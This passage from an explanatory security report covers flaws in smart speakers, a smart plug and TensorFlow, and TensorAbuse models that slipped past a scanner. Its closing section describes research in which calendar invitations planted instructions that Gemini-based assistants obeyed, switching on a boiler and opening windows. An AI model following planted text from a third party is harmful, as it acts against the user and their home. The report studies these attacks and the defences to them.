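Removing Web SQL closed one route into the browsers inside home devices, but the devices still had browsers. On 6 November 2019, three months after Blade Team's Google Home talk, two researchers at the Pwn2Own contest used a different browser flaw to take over an Amazon Echo Show 5, a smart speaker with a screen. Pwn2Own pays researchers for breaking into current products, and its organiser, Zero Day Initiative, passes the details to the manufacturers.

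### The Echo Show's browser

Researchers Amat Cama and Richard Zhu won $60,000 for the attack on the Amazon Echo Show, which Childs (2019), in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2019*, called the contest's first attempt on a home automation device. The flaw was in how the browser handled arrays, the lists of values that programs in web pages use. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Amazon Echo Show Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2020), the browser did not properly check outside data, so a number could overflow before the browser set aside memory. The browser could then reserve too little space.

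The attack required the user to visit a malicious page or open a malicious file. In the demonstration, the device was on a malicious Wi-Fi network, according to Engadget's *Amazon Echo Show falls victim to an old flaw at hacking contest* (2019). Someone who controls a network can sometimes replace an ordinary page with their own, and Cama and Zhu may have delivered their malicious page this way.

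The Echo Show attack resembled Blade Team's route into the Google Home, where a web page also attacked a copy of Chromium inside the device. The Echo Show's copy was out of date, and the Google Home's had also lagged slightly behind Chrome. Brian Gorenc, who directed the contest, called the Echo Show's problem a "patch gap" because Chromium's developers had already fixed the flaw, but the device still ran the older code. He said such gaps were a common factor in many of that year's attacks on connected devices. Cama and Zhu also broke into a Sony and a Samsung television that day through JavaScript flaws.

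Zero Day Initiative says it sent its report to Amazon on 10 December 2019, and by April 2020 it could name a version with the fix. Childs wrote on the contest blog that the pair took control of the device, but the advisory more cautiously describes code running with the permissions of the attacked program. On a well-sandboxed device, that could be much less than full control.

### A Sonos speaker as a wiretap

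The Sonos One, a voice-controlled speaker, had a flaw in the driver for its Wi-Fi chip. *Listen Up* (Herrera and Plaskett, 2024) described how the two researchers used the flaw to record the sound in a room. They worked for the security company NCC Group and presented the attack at Black Hat in August 2024.

A device joining a protected Wi-Fi network exchanges four messages with the access point (the equipment that broadcasts the network) to confirm that both know the password. One message contains an item with a stated length, and the driver subtracted a fixed amount from that length without checking that the length was at least as large. If it was smaller, the result wrapped round to a large number, and the driver copied far too much data into a small space.

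The driver was part of the kernel, the core of the operating system, so this one flaw gave the researchers full control. The speaker always loaded the kernel at the same place in memory, so they did not need a leak to locate it. On the Google Home, Blade Team had to leak memory first and then got only as far as the browser's renderer.

Herrera and Plaskett did not touch the target speaker during the attack, but they had to be within radio range and imitate the home's access point, using the network's real name and password. Sonos' *Security Advisory* (2024) refers to a "low-privileged, close-proximity attacker" but does not mention the password, which a former guest would have but a stranger in the street usually would not.

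Once inside, the researchers installed a program that captured everything the microphone picked up. Plaskett said in an interview quoted in Digital Trends' *A major Sonos exploit was explained at Black Hat* that the program could not recover earlier conversations. The slides for the talk include a step that unmutes the microphone through software, which Barnes's malware could not do on the Echo.

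Of Blade Team's attacks, the one on the Echo is most similar to NCC Group's attack on Sonos. Both ended in silent recording and required access to the victim's Wi-Fi. The Sonos attack was simpler and used neither an altered speaker nor website flaws. But the preparation was similar, since NCC Group used hardware flaws and other researchers' work to extract and decrypt the firmware before looking for bugs in it.

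The driver came from the chip maker MediaTek, so this was another inherited flaw, like the ones in Snappy and SQLite. NCC Group reported it on 20 September 2023, and Sonos released fixes for its two software systems in October and November. In their slides, Herrera and Plaskett wrote that MediaTek sent its own fix to other manufacturers only in January 2024, and that they were "not sure" how many other devices used the chip. They praised Sonos for patching quickly and updating speakers automatically.

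NCC Group's *BlackHat USA 2024* (2024) describes a way to bypass the start-up checks on 24 Sonos products, though an attacker needed physical access or another flaw first. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Sonos Era 100 SMB2 Message Handling Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2024) describes a flaw in how a newer Sonos speaker handles file-sharing messages. An attacker on the same network could use it to leak memory without logging in, and could combine it with other flaws to get root access.

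### The Smart Plug's updates

The Amazon Smart Plug switches whatever is plugged into it on and off. In October 2025, a team from the German security company Neodyme used three bugs to take one over and won $20,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025* (2025). The attack used Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, according to a post that Neodyme (2025) shared. This is consistent with the contest's rules for home devices, which allowed attacks over the local network or a short-range radio link, according to Synacktiv's *Make it Blink*. Synacktiv's team took over a Philips Hue Bridge, which controls lights, by radio.

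One flaw was in how the plug processed updates. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Amazon Smart Plug OTA Update Process Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution* (2026) traces it to missing checks on incoming data, which let an attacker write past the end of a data structure and run code on the plug. The attacker had to be nearby or on the same network but did not need to log in. Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw to Amazon on 5 November 2025 and published it on 12 August 2026, by which time version 3.1.212 had fixed it.

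Blade Team had no equivalent attack, since it imitated the Google Home's update request only to obtain the firmware. Signature checks like the Google Home's do not protect the code that handles an update before the check finishes, though it is unclear at which stage the plug's flaw arose. Exploiting that flaw required about the same access as the last step of the Echo attack.

All three devices had memory-safety bugs caused by unchecked data from outside, and the manufacturers could fix each bug with an update. But the same kind of mistake was still turning up eight years after Blade Team's first TensorFlow reports. Every attack on these devices required either some help from the user or an attacker on or near the home network.

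### TensorFlow's advisories by year

The latest version of TensorFlow's own list has 432 numbered advisories and credits Blade Team with none after 2018.

| Year | Numbered advisories |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 |
| 2019 | 2 |
| 2020 | 34 |
| 2021 | 200 |
| 2022 | 170 |
| 2023 | 20 |

Two Chinese companies, the security company Qihoo 360 and the search company Baidu, account for most of the jump, with credit on 203 of the 234 entries for 2020 and 2021. A Qihoo 360 team is credited on 27 of the 34 entries for 2020. In 2021, Qihoo 360 is credited on 92 entries and Baidu on 86, including two that credit both.

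Most of the 2021 entries for TensorFlow apply to every version before the fix, which suggests that many of the bugs were old and that nobody had looked for them. The increase in entries since 2019 therefore doesn't mean that the code became a hundred times worse. Several entries for 2020 credit "variant analysis" alongside Qihoo 360, meaning that somebody took one reported bug and looked for the same mistake elsewhere, so a single discovery could produce several advisories.

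Fifteen of the 2021 entries record the same kind of error, division by zero, in different parts of TensorFlow Lite before version 2.5.0. Many others describe a failed "CHECK", a test that deliberately stops the program when a value is wrong. In the annual totals, such a crash counts the same as a heap buffer overflow, which is much more serious.

The extra searching found real bugs, and programmers were also adding new ones, since some entries begin at a recent version. More bugs also appeared in several of the places where Blade Team had found them. Baidu reported another null pointer dereference in the GIF decoder in 2019, and the 2023 entries include a crash on opening a GIF with several frames. In 2021 TensorFlow's developers found a missing check in the code that loads checkpoints. They had fixed the original bugs, but this code still had to interpret complicated files from outside.

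By 2022 more groups were searching for flaws. A laboratory at Brown University received credit on 42 entries, and TensorFlow's developers found 39 themselves. The fall to 20 entries in 2023 is weak evidence about the code, because all of them concern version 2.12.0 or earlier and the list probably stops partway through the year. Other catalogues include later flaws. Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects, shows a TensorFlow flaw published in September 2025 that lets an attacker stop the program. *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists one from February 2026 involving HDF5, a library for storing data.

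### Hostile models that need no bug

*My model is malware to you* describes TensorAbuse, an attack that relies on TensorFlow's normal functions, so fixing every bug on the list would not protect users from it.

TensorFlow has thousands of functions, but an attacker can use only those that TensorFlow saves with the model, because the victim receives the model and not the program that created it. The researchers developed a method for finding these functions, then used language models to sort them by what they can do, such as access files or send messages over a network, and identified five main capabilities. They built five basic operations from 20 functions and combined them into four complete attacks.

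The choice of functions made the attacks hard to spot. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) notes that TensorFlow's standard functions for reading and writing files are an obvious warning sign in a model. A function that can open a file attracts less attention if its name and usual purpose suggest something else. That may be why the two model-sharing sites and the scanner, ModelScan, missed all four attacks in the 2025 tests. The researchers reported their findings to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan's makers.

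Memory-safety fixes do not stop a TensorAbuse model because they enforce limits the programmers intended, and the model stays within those limits. TensorFlow's developers would have to remove useful functions, restrict what a model may do, or sandbox the whole program to stop the attack.

Keras, a simpler interface for building TensorFlow models, let developers store Python code inside a model, and older versions could run that code when somebody loaded the file. Google considered the danger sufficiently documented and "therefore not a vulnerability", according to CERT Coordination Center's *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024). The centre, which coordinates the reporting of security flaws, published a CVE anyway to give users a reason to update. It argued that many people reasonably expect a model only to calculate predictions. Keras 2.13 refuses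 to load such code by default, but only for models in the newer file format.

Monitoring a model while it runs may detect attacks better than inspecting its file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested a monitor called RE-MOAT on the four published TensorAbuse attacks, and it detected all of them at runtime. The result is encouraging, but four known attacks are a small test, and an attacker who knows about the monitor would try to evade it.

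### Calendar invitations that open windows

Blade Team attacked the browser, music software and website around a speaker's AI, but never the AI itself. The attacks would have worked much the same without the assistant. Newer assistants give attackers another way in, because they use large language models to decide which actions to take and can control other devices in the home.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. They sent calendar invitations whose titles contained instructions for the assistant. When the user later asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles and followed the instructions. In the researchers' home, it switched on the lights and a boiler and opened the windows. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, provided that the victim's calendar accepted the invitation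 and the assistant had access to the devices.

This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in material that the assistant will read while helping someone else, and never speaks to the assistant directly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the cause as a mismatch of authority, in which the sender of an invitation has no right to direct the assistant, but the assistant does not reliably separate the sender's text from the user's wishes.

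Google had tried to limit how parts of the assistant could affect each other. The part that read the calendar could not operate the windows, and only a central model could start either part. But the central model received the calendar's contents, including the planted text, as part of the answer.

The study covered 14 kinds of attack, including leaking emails and starting a video call that showed the user. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats as high risk or worse, though on their own list it is ten of 14, or 71%. These ratings depend on a scoring system that they adapted from the car industry. Not every threat was a new experiment, since they took the disinformation threat from earlier work and extrapolated the self-spreading worm from the email attack. The evidence for the home-device attacks is stronger because the researchers carried them out and filmed them.

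Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and then introduced several defences, including more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and software that looks for planted instructions. Its statement called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had used them to open real windows. They estimated that the defences they recommended could bring even the worst threats down to medium risk, but they did not repeat the attacks against Google's improved version.

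The attack required little skill compared with Wu and Qian's months of work on the Echo. An attacker can also send an invitation from another country, without access to the victim's Wi-Fi, and sending a second one takes almost no effort. However, a successful invitation lets the attacker do only what the assistant is allowed to do. It does not provide root access, and Google can tighten the assistant's permissions without updating the firmware on every lamp and boiler.

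However, no check comparable to the missing length check can stop these attacks, because no simple rule separates an instruction from a sentence that merely looks like one. Developers can make planted text less likely to work and require confirmation before potentially harmful actions. The problem was still widespread in April 2026, when *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cited tests in which such attacks succeeded 50–80% of the time against coding assistants already in use. Those assistants work on software rather than household devices, but they have the same difficulty deciding whose instructions to follow.
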